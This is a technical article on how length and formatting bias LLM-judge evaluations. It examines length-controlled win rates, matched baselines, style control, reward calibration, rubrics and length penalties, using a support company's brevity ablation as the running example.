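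The raw win rate was closer than the corrected rate to the human one in all three rows. It was also closer for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B with each of the three prompts. For Llama's concise answers, the human rate was 5.7%, the raw rate 11.1% and the corrected rate 25.7%. For all three models' concise answers, the human rate was below both the raw and corrected rates, so those two rates can't be used as the ends of a plausible range.

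These results count against the idea that the judge penalised brevity unfairly. The judge rated the concise answers slightly higher than people did, so moving its verdicts towards 50% could only widen the gap. In the last row, people clearly preferred the longer answers, but the corrected win rate shows no improvement. Length alone may have impressed them, but it is at least as likely that the longer answers contained more of what they wanted, and that the correction removed the credit for that too.

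#### Did the raters know that someone had asked for brevity?

Hu and colleagues apparently did not show their human raters the brevity prompt, since their description of the study doesn't mention doing so. They recruited 25 people from the tech industry who had experience with language models, divided the 805 questions into eight parts, and gave each part to five raters. The screen showed the question and two answers, labelled "Left" and "Right" in random order.

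The short answers therefore probably got no credit for following the instruction. Readers who had asked for brevity themselves might have voted differently, but we can't tell from the study by how much. The prompt was also harsher than the one Dubois and colleagues used, for which no human figure exists, so we can't assume that the 39-point loss is typical of brief answers.

### Baseline answers of matching length

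Hu and colleagues propose matching answers by length before the judge compares them, instead of correcting the win rate afterwards. GPT-4 wrote baseline answers in five word ranges, from 0–200 up to 800–1,000, and the judge compares each tested answer with the baseline from the same range. A 130-word answer is then compared with a baseline answer of under 200 words, instead of with baseline answers that average 364 words.

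Under these conditions, the judge's win rates closely matched those from human raters. GPT-4's concise answers had a win rate of 29.6% with human raters and 28.4% with the judge, while its detailed answers had 56.0% and 55.4%. Across all three models and all three prompts, the two rates never differed by more than 1.2 points.

The method is also useful when training changes answer length. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The largest model's average answer grew from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and by 7.0 points against length-matched answers, so most of the improvement remained once extra length gave no advantage.

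In an ablation of a brevity instruction, however, a matched baseline changes what the win rate measures. The human win rate for the same concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6% when the baseline changed from GPT-4's default answers to answers it wrote when told to stay under 200 words. If the company's concise answers omit the app-store exception and the short baseline answers omit it too, the comparison won't reveal the omission. It can show whether "be concise" is a good way to get a 120-word answer, but not what customers lose when the company stops sending 300-word ones.

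The matching is also coarse. Baseline answers in the lowest range averaged 146 words, so a tested answer of 40 words is still compared with one that may be more than three times as long. This may explain part of the 20-point loss that remained for GPT-4's concise answers. Matching barely changed the human-judged win rate of Llama 3 70B's concise answers (5.7% to 7.2%) and slightly lowered that of Qwen 1.5 72B's. Narrower ranges would help but would require more baseline answers.

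Hu and colleagues mention other limits. The method assumes that content can keep its quality at different lengths, which isn't true of every question, and an answer written to fill 800 words may have its own oddities. GPT-4 both wrote the baselines and judged the results, and the method doesn't correct for layout.

### Should human votes be the target?

One defense of the length-controlled win rate is that human votes don't purely reflect quality either. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its users may notice surface features more readily than factual errors. If people favor longer answers as the judge does, agreement between them shows a shared bias, and a correction that moves scores away from human votes might still bring those scores closer to what serves the reader.

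To settle this, researchers would need to measure how well readers do with answers of different lengths, not only which answers they choose. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a small start in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They gave 24 professionals 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, a critical-thinking test that employers use in hiring. Each question came with a step-by-step analysis and a conclusion by GPT-5, and the participants had to decide whether the answer was correct. For seven of the 15 questions, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one and left the reasoning as it was.

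| Length of the GPT-5 answer | Spotted a wrong answer (95% interval) | Accepted a correct answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The participants caught errors most often in medium-length answers. If that is right, the best length for a reader is somewhere in the middle, and a win rate that keeps rising with length would be a poor way to find it.

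The evidence is thin, though. The intervals overlap, and there were only seven wrong answers, or two or three at each of the three lengths. A single unusually obvious error could have produced the peak in the middle. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, so the company's 120-word replies would probably count as long in this study, and its results don't apply to 300-word replies. Friedman and colleagues also didn't ask which answers people preferred. They cite a note-taking experiment in which people preferred more help from an AI system but scored better on a test after an intermediate amount, which more directly suggests that preference and benefit can differ.

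This gives a reason to doubt that 10.8% reflects the true quality of the concise answers, but no particular reason to think 35.2% is closer, because the regression wasn't fitted to reader performance. The support company could get better evidence from its own customers, for instance by checking how many still choose the wrong refund procedure after reading each version.

### When every answer gets shorter

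Even if the aim of the correction is right, it has a statistical problem when answers are written under a brevity instruction. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing questions where the tested answer was much shorter than the baseline with questions where the two were about equally long. A comparison of two different models usually includes both kinds. An effective brevity instruction shortens almost every answer, leaving almost no questions where the lengths are equal, so the corrected win rate, which estimates the result at equal length, is an extrapolation.

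Suppose the concise answers are 180 words shorter on average, with a standard deviation of 60 words. A typical answer then has d / s = −3, and tanh(−3) is −0.995. For an answer only 120 words shorter the value is −0.96, and for one 240 words shorter it is −0.999. The length feature is practically the same for every question, which makes the length term a constant, just like the model term. The verdicts determine only the sum of the two. If the raw win rate is 22%, all of these combinations fit:

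| Length coefficient | Model term | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.26 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.92 | −0.35 | 22% | 41% |
| 1.27 | 0 | 22% | 50% |
| 1.67 | +0.40 | 22% | 60% |

The instruction could be very harmful, harmless or helpful, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't help the company decide which. The software will still return a single number, which depends largely on the regularisation. A penalty on φ like the one Dubois and colleagues added pushes the result towards the first row, where the correction does almost nothing. A weaker penalty could give a very different number from the same verdicts.

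A few answers of equal length can make the correction worse. Suppose 40 of the company's 200 questions are simple, such as where to change a password. The concise and ordinary answers to these are equally long and equally good, so each wins half the time. On the other 160 questions, the concise answers are much shorter and omit things customers need, so their 15% win rate is fair. The raw win rate over all 200 is 22%. A regression without an instruction term or regularisation gives a corrected win rate of 50%, because the two assistants do equally well when their answers are the same length. The correction removes the entire loss, even though all of it in this example came from worse answers.

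The truncation trick produces this same pattern, but it can also arise without cheating. A sensible model shortens answers most when there is most to cut, and those answers are often the ones that can lose something important.

Hu and colleagues' figures may contain an example of unstable extrapolation in the other direction. As GPT-4's answers grew from an average of 708 words to 913, the raw win rate fell by about 4 points, but the corrected one fell by 18, from 54.3% to 36.2%. Few of the answers stretched towards 1,000 words can have been close in length to the baseline answers, so the regression had little data for estimating how they would have done at equal length. These longer answers may well be worse too, which would explain part of the drop.

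The company can reduce the problem by adding data in which length varies for a known reason. The padded pairs it made to test its judge would work because both answers in each pair have the same content. Suppose the judge prefers the longer version in 60% of these pairs, counting a tie as half, and that the padding adds as many words as the brevity instruction removes. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Adding this to the concise answers' log-odds of −1.26 gives −0.86, which is a corrected win rate of 30%.

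That figure comes from verdicts measured at the relevant lengths, unlike the 41% or the 50%. But it assumes that padding affects the judge as much when one answer is better as when both are equally good. If length matters mainly when the answers are close in quality, even 30% is too high for the concise answers.

### Controlling for layout as well

Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression can handle other biases if the analyst adds a term for each. Chatbot Arena's operators did this for layout in August 2024, using the votes of human visitors. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, called style control.

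Their ranking already used a logistic regression (the Bradley-Terry model) that gives each model a strength and predicts the winner of a vote from the difference. Style control adds four features to it, namely the length of the answers and the numbers of markdown headings, bold passages and lists. For each one the regression uses the relative difference between answers A and B:

(feature A − feature B) / (feature A + feature B)

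LMSYS then normalises the result so that the coefficients are comparable. Unlike AlpacaEval's formula, a relative difference treats answers of 500 and 520 tokens as almost equal in length but answers of 20 and 40 tokens as very different, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
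| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. When length was left out, lists seemed to matter more than three times as much, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. A company that corrects only for layout could easily misread a preference for length as a preference for bullet points. Mistaking a preference for layout for one for length is a smaller risk here, since the length coefficient hardly changes when the layout features are left out.

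Style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The ranking is based on human votes, so the small layout coefficients don't contradict the strong preference for markdown that Soumik found in several judge models.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression may then attribute part of the improvement to length. The post announced randomised trials as a next step. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), the copy on the platform's current website, still lists them as future work.

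Arena, as the platform now calls itself, still uses this method and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes collected inside ordinary chats have counted towards the rankings since May 2026. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), Scale AI's rival ranking controls for length, markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

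The extrapolation problem is worse when an instruction fixes the format. If "answer in JSON" removes every heading, the heading feature is (0 − k) / (0 + k) = −1 for any number k > 0 of headings in the ordinary answer. The feature never varies except on questions where neither answer has a heading, so no regression on these verdicts alone can separate the effect of missing headings from the effect of everything else the instruction changed. Counting headings also doesn't measure how a judge reacts to braces and field names. Publishing results with and without the correction, as Arena does, at least shows readers how much the correction changes them.

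### Calibrating scores for single answers

Win-rate corrections need pairs of answers, but the support company's judge marks one answer at a time. The method of Huang and colleagues works on such scores directly. They developed it for reward models, and assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the answer's length:

observed reward = true reward + bias(length)

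The simplest version estimates the bias at 300 words by averaging the rewards of all answers of about that length. It then subtracts this average from each of those answers' rewards, leaving a calibrated reward that shows whether the answer scored higher or lower than others of similar length. A more robust version fits a smooth curve through the rewards, giving more weight to nearby lengths and less to outliers. Neither version needs new training or human labels, and calibrating 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

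On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the smooth version raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. The worst result was a loss of about one point. The average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Because the curve can slope either way, the method also works on a reward model biased toward short answers, where a fixed penalty per word would increase the bias. Calibrating for markdown instead of length gave a smaller gain of 1.86 points.

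Huang and colleagues state three assumptions. The data must contain enough answers at every length, and the bias must change gradually with length. The third and most demanding assumption is that average answer quality is the same at every length.

That may be close enough to true to be useful in a large mixture of models and questions, but in the company's ablation it assumes the answer to the question being tested. Nearly all the answers of around 120 words are concise ones, with a mean score of 7.1, and nearly all those of around 300 words are ordinary ones, with a mean of 7.8. Subtracting the local average from each score leaves both groups with a mean of zero, so the calibrated difference between them is zero. It would also be zero if the concise answers had averaged 3.

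Huang and colleagues recognise that quality and length may be related, and include a constant that controls how much of the estimated bias to subtract. Someone still has to choose its value, which can't be determined from the ablation scores. The company could instead estimate the curve from its padded answers, which get longer without changing in content. If padding a 120-word answer to 300 words raises its score by 0.3, the company would subtract 0.3 from the ordinary answers' mean of 7.8, leaving a gap of 0.4 between the ordinary and concise answers.

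## Do blinding and rubrics stop length and style from counting?

A length-controlled win rate adjusts verdicts after the judge has given them. A company can also try to stop length and layout from influencing the judge, either by hiding information from it (blinding) or by giving it a list of criteria to score separately (a rubric). Both are worth doing, but neither removes length bias, because the judge has to read the answer, which reveals roughly how long it is.

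### What can a company hide from the judge?

| Feature | How to hide it | What still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Leave it out of the judge's prompt | Habits of wording that the judge may find familiar |
| Prompt version | Leave out the system prompt and labels such as "concise" | The short answers are still short |
| Answer order | Randomise it, or judge each pair in both orders | Nothing, if the script works |
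| Markdown | Strip it from both answers with a program | The order of the points and the length of the sentences |
| Length | Not possible without changing the answer | Everything |

Hiding the names and versions takes little effort, but it is easy to reveal them by accident. If the company's script calls its two inputs "baseline" and "concise" and copies those names into the judge's prompt, the prompt reveals which is which. An answer that opens with "Here is a short answer" also gives away its version. The gain from hiding names may be small, since Ansari and colleagues found that showing the writers' names made little difference to self-preference.

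Hiding the markdown probably matters more, because four of the five judges in Soumik's test strongly preferred answers that had it. Soumik recommends either putting all answers into the same format before judging or telling the judge to disregard formatting. The first option is safer because it doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction. A program is better than a language model for removing the formatting, since the model may also reword or drop sentences.

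When the company is testing a format instruction, stripping the formatting removes what the instruction was meant to change. Customers see the layout, and numbered steps may help them, but a score for the stripped text measures only the words. The company can have the judge score both the original and the stripped answers, and treat the difference as the effect of the layout on that judge. It still needs evidence from customers to find out whether the layout helps them.

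Nothing comparable works for length. Cutting the 300-word answers to 120 words would remove facts, and padding the short ones would make the judge score text that customers never receive.

### Should the judge see the word limit?

A judge that sees only the customer's question may mark down a reply for being short, even though the assistant was following an instruction to be brief. Showing the judge the instruction can remedy this, but it creates two other problems.

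A single score combines instruction-following and quality. Suppose the instruction is "100 words or fewer". The judge might give 6 out of 10 both to an accurate 130-word reply and to an 80-word reply that leaves out the refund deadline. The company can't tell from the score which fault to fix.

The other problem is specific to ablations, where the assistant wrote the ordinary answers without any limit. If the judge sees the limit when it scores them, nearly all of them break a rule that the assistant never received. The instruction would then look beneficial almost regardless of how good the answers were.

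A compromise is to tell the judge about the reader instead of the length limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* points out that a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. Context usually determines which, for instance whether the user is on a phone, at a laptop or talking to a voice assistant. The support company could tell the judge, for both versions, that the customer is reading on a phone and wants to solve one problem. The judge can then consider brevity fairly without treating the ordinary answers as violations. The description might also push the judge too far towards short answers, so the company should rerun its padded pairs with the new prompt.

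#### An automatic loss for breaking the limit

AlpacaEval-LI, the benchmark introduced in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, uses a program to enforce the length limit. An answer that exceeds the limit automatically loses to the baseline. Otherwise, a judge compares the two answers in the usual way, seeing only the original question without the limit.

For each question, the shortest of the answers by GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large serves as the baseline, and its length sets the limit. Any answer within the limit is therefore as long as the baseline or shorter. A judge biased towards longer answers would put answers within the limit at a slight disadvantage, but a much smaller one than if it compared a 120-word reply with a 300-word one.

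The 2024 results show how much the automatic loss affects the final score. The last column gives the win rate among only the answers that stayed within the limit, calculated by dividing each win rate by the share of answers that did.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among obedient answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
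| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

Llama 3 70B has the highest win rate, mainly because it kept to the word limit so often. When GPT-4 Turbo kept to the limit, the judge preferred its answer in 58% of comparisons, against 43% for Llama. The last column isn't a clean measure of quality either, because each model obeyed on a different set of questions. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, broke the limit most often when it was above 200 words. Still, someone who saw only the win rates could easily mistake Llama's better compliance for better short answers.

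An automatic loss for exceeding the limit is also harsh. If the limit is 100 words, an excellent answer of 101 words scores the same as one of 600. That makes sense when the limit is physical, such as the space in a text message, but most customers using a support assistant wouldn't notice the extra word.

#### Reporting obedience and content separately

The company can measure length and content separately. A program can count the words and report the share of answers within the limit, and the judge can score the content without being shown the limit. For example, 82% of the answers might meet the limit, and the answers overall might lose 4% of the facts customers need. A manager can weigh those two numbers and decide whether to make the instruction firmer or to protect certain facts from being cut.

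The content score should still include the answers that went over the limit, or the comparison will probably be skewed towards easier questions.

Programs count words differently, so the counting rule needs to be chosen carefully. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* uses a standard text-processing library and leaves out punctuation. A company would have to decide whether web addresses, code and JSON field names count as words. A program also can't fully check an instruction with an exception, such as Anthropic's limit of 100 words unless the task required more. It can list the answers that went over the limit, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether the extra words were necessary.

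### Does it help to tell the judge to ignore length?

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge in its prompt to ignore length. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to generate job interviews from 100 summarised career histories. For each history, each model wrote one interview from a single prompt and another with two agents talking to each other. The same two models then judged pairs of interviews, choosing the one less likely to have been written by an AI. The judges' prompt included the line "Do not consider conversation length as a factor".

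To check whether the instruction worked, De Baer and colleagues regressed each interview's ranking on its length. Longer interviews ranked lower with both judges, but the effect was minimal, though statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the instruction effectively counters length bias.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the paper reports no run without the line telling judges to ignore length. These judges might have been just as indifferent to length without it. The regression also has length as its only explanatory variable, although the interviews came from two methods that differed in both length and quality. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-agent interviews won 71% of their comparisons and the single-prompt ones won 2%. If one method's interviews were both more convincing and somewhat shorter or longer, the regression would attribute part of the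 difference in win rate to length.

When De Baer and colleagues divided each interview's length by its number of turns, they found a stronger effect in the opposite direction, with both judges preferring interviews with longer turns. Longer turns may sound more human in a job interview, or a judge told to ignore the length of the whole conversation may still respond to the length of its parts. The equivalent for support answers would be a judge that disregards the total word count but rewards longer explanations of each step.

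The company can test such a line in an afternoon by scoring its padded pairs once with the line and once without. If the padded versions lose their advantage, the line works for that judge on those questions. The company should also include pairs in which the longer answer has a fact that the shorter one lacks, because a judge told to ignore length may stop giving credit for completeness.

### Order swapping, rubrics and step-by-step reasoning compared

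Soumik tested several remedies on the same five judges, which allows a direct comparison. The plain prompt asked for a verdict and a reason. Four alternatives changed it as follows:

- Order swapping kept the plain prompt and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie.
- The rubric prompt asked for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and then a verdict.
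- The step-by-step prompt required a written analysis before the verdict.
- The combined version merged the rubric with step-by-step analysis and ran it in both orders.

The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human verdict on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. A dagger marks a significant difference from the plain prompt (p < 0.05) in Soumik's main regression, before any correction for multiple tests.

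| Judge | Plain | Order swapping | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% † | 69.5% † |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% † |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% † | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% † |

The combined version produced the largest gains, at 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed under any remedy, although with 400 pairs the test could easily miss a true gain of less than 4 or 5 points. The rubric alone made no significant difference to any judge.

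With 20 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance. Soumik therefore corrects for multiple tests, but reports three surviving gains in some places and two in others. Both counts can be right, depending on which test the p-values come from. With the regression's p-values, Claude's two gains and Flash's gain from the combined version survive. With p-values from McNemar's test, a simpler paired test, Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning drops out, leaving two.

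Some of the improvement came from how often the judges declared ties. A judge can match more human verdicts by declaring ties about as often as humans do, even if length still affects it just as much. The human verdict was a tie in 97 of the 400 pairs. Under the plain prompt, Flash declared only 17 ties, so it could match at most 17 of those 97. With the combined version, Flash declared 65 ties, while Claude's count fell from 98 to 50.

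The results were different on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, so a tie is always wrong. Order swapping lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama, all statistically significant after correction. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, while the combined version lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%.

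The support company's pairs probably include both kinds. Most of its concise answers may be as good as the ordinary ones, and a few omit an exception that costs the customer money. If the judge penalizes the omission in only one order, order swapping turns a clear loss into a tie. The company should read the tied answers before counting those ties as harmless.

#### Better agreement, but more credit for length

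None of the remedies reliably reduced length bias, and some seem to have increased it. These are the scores on the 50 expansion pairs, with positive values for a preference for the longer answer:

| Judge | Plain | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
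| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

With so few pairs, most of these changes could individually be due to chance. But four of the five judges moved towards the longer answer under the combined version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away from it. Soumik calls reducing length bias across models an open problem.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias more, lowering the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude, though both are still strong preferences. With the combined version, the preference barely changed in Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.74, and rose slightly in Claude, to 0.73.

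Claude gained the most agreement with people from the combined version, but it also went from slightly favouring short answers to slightly favouring long ones. So a company that picks its judge prompt by agreement with human votes may choose one that is worse for testing a brevity instruction. The human voters may have favoured longer answers, in which case a judge that learns to agree with them will too.

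### Why rubrics help, and why long answers still score higher

Soumik's rubric is weak. Its criteria are general, and two of them, completeness and depth of reasoning, could easily lead a judge to reward length. The judge also gave its verdict separately from its scores, so the verdict didn't have to follow from them. A stronger rubric lists facts that a good answer to the particular question must contain. The judge decides whether each fact is present, and a program adds up the results.

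Lists of named facts help because they replace one vague decision with several narrow ones. An impression of effort can affect a judge's response to "How good is this answer from 1 to 10?" much more than its response to "Does the answer give the 30-day limit?" Anyone who doubts a score can also look up which decision caused it.

Judge models seem to make such narrow decisions well. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians write 1,536 medical test items in Chinese with 6,411 separate criteria. On 1,296 of these decisions, their automated grader agreed with the majority of three physicians 94.5% of the time, while individual physicians agreed with a reference based on their colleagues 92.3% of the time. Agreement was lower, both between the grader and the physicians and among the physicians, on whether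 an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, which takes more interpretation. All the answers in this check came from one model, so the grader might do worse on answers written in another style.

A grader can judge each criterion accurately and still give longer answers higher totals, because more text has more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 of the clinical scenarios. The median length rose from about 510 characters to 1,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from about 820 to 2,520 for Qwen3.8-Max. Extra text carried a risk, because an answer received no points if it contained an error that the physicians had listed as critical to safety, but both models' average scores still rose with length.

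Extra text can earn points in three ways. It may contain a fact that the patient or customer needs, in which case the higher score is right. It may be a guess, as when an answer lists eight possible diagnoses so that one of them matches the criterion. Or it may mention the fact only vaguely, and the grader gives credit anyway. Only the last is a judge's bias in the usual sense. Rewarding guesses is a flaw in the rubric, which the rubric's writer can reduce by adding a criterion for committing to one diagnosis or by deducting points for wrong ones.

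### The length adjustment in HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, published in April 2026, is a rubric benchmark that subtracts points for length. It has 525 cases drawn from clinicians' conversations with an AI system. Each case has its own criteria, with positive points for what a good answer contains and negative points for mistakes. The basic score s is the number of points earned divided by the number of positive points available. The adjusted score is

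adjusted score = s − c(L − 2000)

where L is the length of the answer in characters and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 2,000 characters, or about 330 English words, keeps its score. For one of 4,400 characters the deduction is 0.0000294 × 2,400 = 0.071, or about 7 points out of 100. An answer of 1,000 characters gains 0.029, or about 3 points.

The length adjustment deducts only 0.44 points for a 150-character sentence. If a criterion is worth 5% of the available points, a sentence that meets it gains about eleven times what it loses. Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of meeting that criterion raises the expected score. The adjustment therefore discourages long stretches of text that meet no criterion, but a system can still raise its score by adding doubtful claims.

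#### Bias and content in one slope

Using the constant c as a slope assumes that every extra 1,000 characters adds 2.94 points the answer didn't deserve. One way to estimate such a slope is to have the same model answer the same questions at different lengths and measure how fast the score rises, as Zhao and colleagues did.

But a model asked for more detail adds facts as well as words. Suppose its score rises by 3 points for every extra 1,000 characters (the numbers are invented). If padding the answers without adding facts raises the score by only 1 point per 1,000 characters, then 1 point is the grader's bias and the other 2 come from content that the physicians asked for. Subtracting all 3 would penalise an answer for including a warning about a dangerous drug combination. An experiment that compares detailed and concise prompts measures only the total, so it can't separate the bias from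 the effect of the added content.

Zhao and colleagues also report a different measure for some of their results, which multiplies the score by 2,000 and divides by the number of characters. It penalises length much more heavily than HealthBench Professional's formula. An answer that scores 60 at 4,000 characters drops to 30, whereas HealthBench Professional's formula would take off about 6 points. The measure also favours very short answers. A 200-character answer that earns 10 points out of 100 would get 100, and beat a 2,000-character answer that earns 60. The measure has some use for describing how densely an answer packs its content, but a company that optimised for it would end up with extremely terse answers.

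#### How one system adapted to the adjustment

Developers respond to a length penalty once they know about it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system built by their company, TietAI, and its results on HealthBench Professional. The system's answers averaged 4,383 characters. For a new version, they prompted it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to "cut verbosity, never content". The prompt listed what could go, such as introductions and filler between points, and what had to stay, including drug doses, time windows and warning signs. The average fell to 2,789 characters.

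With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the gain mainly to the length penalty, which they estimate shrank by about 4.7 points. If so, the score before the penalty must have dropped by about 3.6 points, since the final score rose by only 1.1. About 80 of the 525 answers scored zero in each version. If scores can't go below zero, the smaller penalty didn't help those answers, and the drop is nearer to 3 points. The system seems to have lost some content that the rubrics rewarded, but the smaller penalty more than made up for it.

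Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that the shorter answers kept their clinical content, because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. That count can't detect a partial loss, such as an answer that used to meet five criteria and now meets four, because neither version scores zero.

The second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the shorter answers a lower score, 65.9 instead of 67.7. One footnote reverses the direction of this change, but the tables and the discussion agree that the score fell. Both judges' changes are smaller than the reported standard error of a single score, about 2.3 points, so neither is firm evidence that shorter answers score higher or lower. All of these results come from the system's developers.

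Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that their own answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest mean rubric score, 0.47. The mean was 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for answers of 4,000 to 5,000. They attribute the low scores of the shortest answers to missing required facts. But refusals and failed answers are also short and would also lower the mean, so these figures don't show that lengthening a short answer would raise its score by 0.2.

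If the pattern is even roughly right, a straight line describes it poorly, because the score rises steeply up to about 2,000 characters and much more slowly after that. If these means are scores before the deduction, they rise by only about 1.5 points per 1,000 characters between the last two groups, so the formula's fixed rate would deduct roughly twice as many points as the extra length added. Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest that clinicians check the relation between length and quality, that the benchmark test whether it levels off, and that references and supplementary material not count towards the length.

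The support company shouldn't use the formula's constant, because it is for clinical answers under a particular set of rubrics. The company's replies of 120 and 300 words come to roughly 700 and 1,800 characters, and the formula would give the shorter one an advantage of about 3 points out of 100. The company's padded pairs give it an estimate for its own questions and judge.

### A sample rubric for "100 words or fewer"

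For the refund question, the company can use a rubric like this one:

| Check | Made by | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has 100 words or fewer | Program | None; reported separately |
| It says that an annual plan can be refunded within 30 days | Judge | +3 |
| It says that other terms apply to plans bought through an app store | Judge | +3 |
| It names the menu where the customer starts the refund | Judge | +2 |
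| It gives a deadline, condition or step that contradicts the refund policy | Judge | −4 |

The judge sees the customer's question, the refund policy and one answer without its markdown. It doesn't see the word limit, the other answer or the version of the prompt. Its instructions could read:

> For each statement in the list, reply yes or no. If yes, copy the words from the answer that justify it. If you can't find such words, reply no. Give no credit for details that aren't in the list, and count each fact only once, even if the answer repeats it.

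A program adds up the points and divides by 8. The 300-word answer meets all three positive criteria and scores 100%. The two-sentence answer that omits the app-store exception scores 5 out of 8, or 63%. The company can see that the lower score reflects a real omission and that the length limit didn't cause it, because a 32-word reply can earn full marks: "You can get a refund on an annual plan within 30 days of buying it, from the Billing menu. If you bought it through an app store, the store's terms apply instead."

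The fixed maximum limits the advantage of length. Once an answer has met the three criteria, more words can't raise its score, though they can introduce a mistake and lower it. This works only if the criteria are sensible. If the company writes them by listing everything in the long answers, the short answers are bound to fail. Someone who knows the product should write the criteria from the policy and from what customers need, before reading any of the answers.

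Writing 200 such lists takes time, so the company could start with the questions that involve deadlines, exceptions or money, where a short answer can do the most damage. The result would then apply only to those questions.

The rubric also gives no credit for helpful but unlisted facts or for saving the customer's time. If both versions score 100%, the company knows that the shorter one includes every listed fact, and it can choose that version for other reasons. Tone and clarity need a separate check, preferably by people.

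Before relying on the scores, the company should run its padded answers through the rubric. They contain the same facts as the originals, so they should get the same points. If they get more, the judge is giving credit for vague mentions, and the words it copied will show where. A person can tighten the criterion, for instance by requiring the number 30 instead of "a time limit". Rewording a criterion is much easier than finding out why a judge gave an answer 7 instead of 8.

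## How can mediation analysis separate length from quality?

Mediation analysis splits an instruction's effect on the score into a part that comes from the change in answer length and a part that doesn't. It needs only the scores and word counts that the company already has. A rubric of named facts shows what a short answer left out, but someone has to write one for every question.

The company wants to separate bias from real loss of quality, which mediation analysis alone can't do. Shortened answers usually lose facts as well as words, so the part of the effect that passes through length includes both bias and real loss. Separating them takes a further experiment, such as the padding test.

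### Four effects of one instruction

Let T be 1 when the prompt includes the instruction and 0 when it doesn't. M(1) and M(0) are the lengths an answer would have with and without the instruction. Y(t, m) is the score the answer would get with the instruction set to t and the length set to m. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because some of them never occur. E means the average over all questions.

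| Effect | Notation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | How much does adding the instruction change the score? |
| Controlled direct effect at length m | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | How much would it change the score if every answer had m words? |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | How much would it change the score if each answer kept its ordinary length? |
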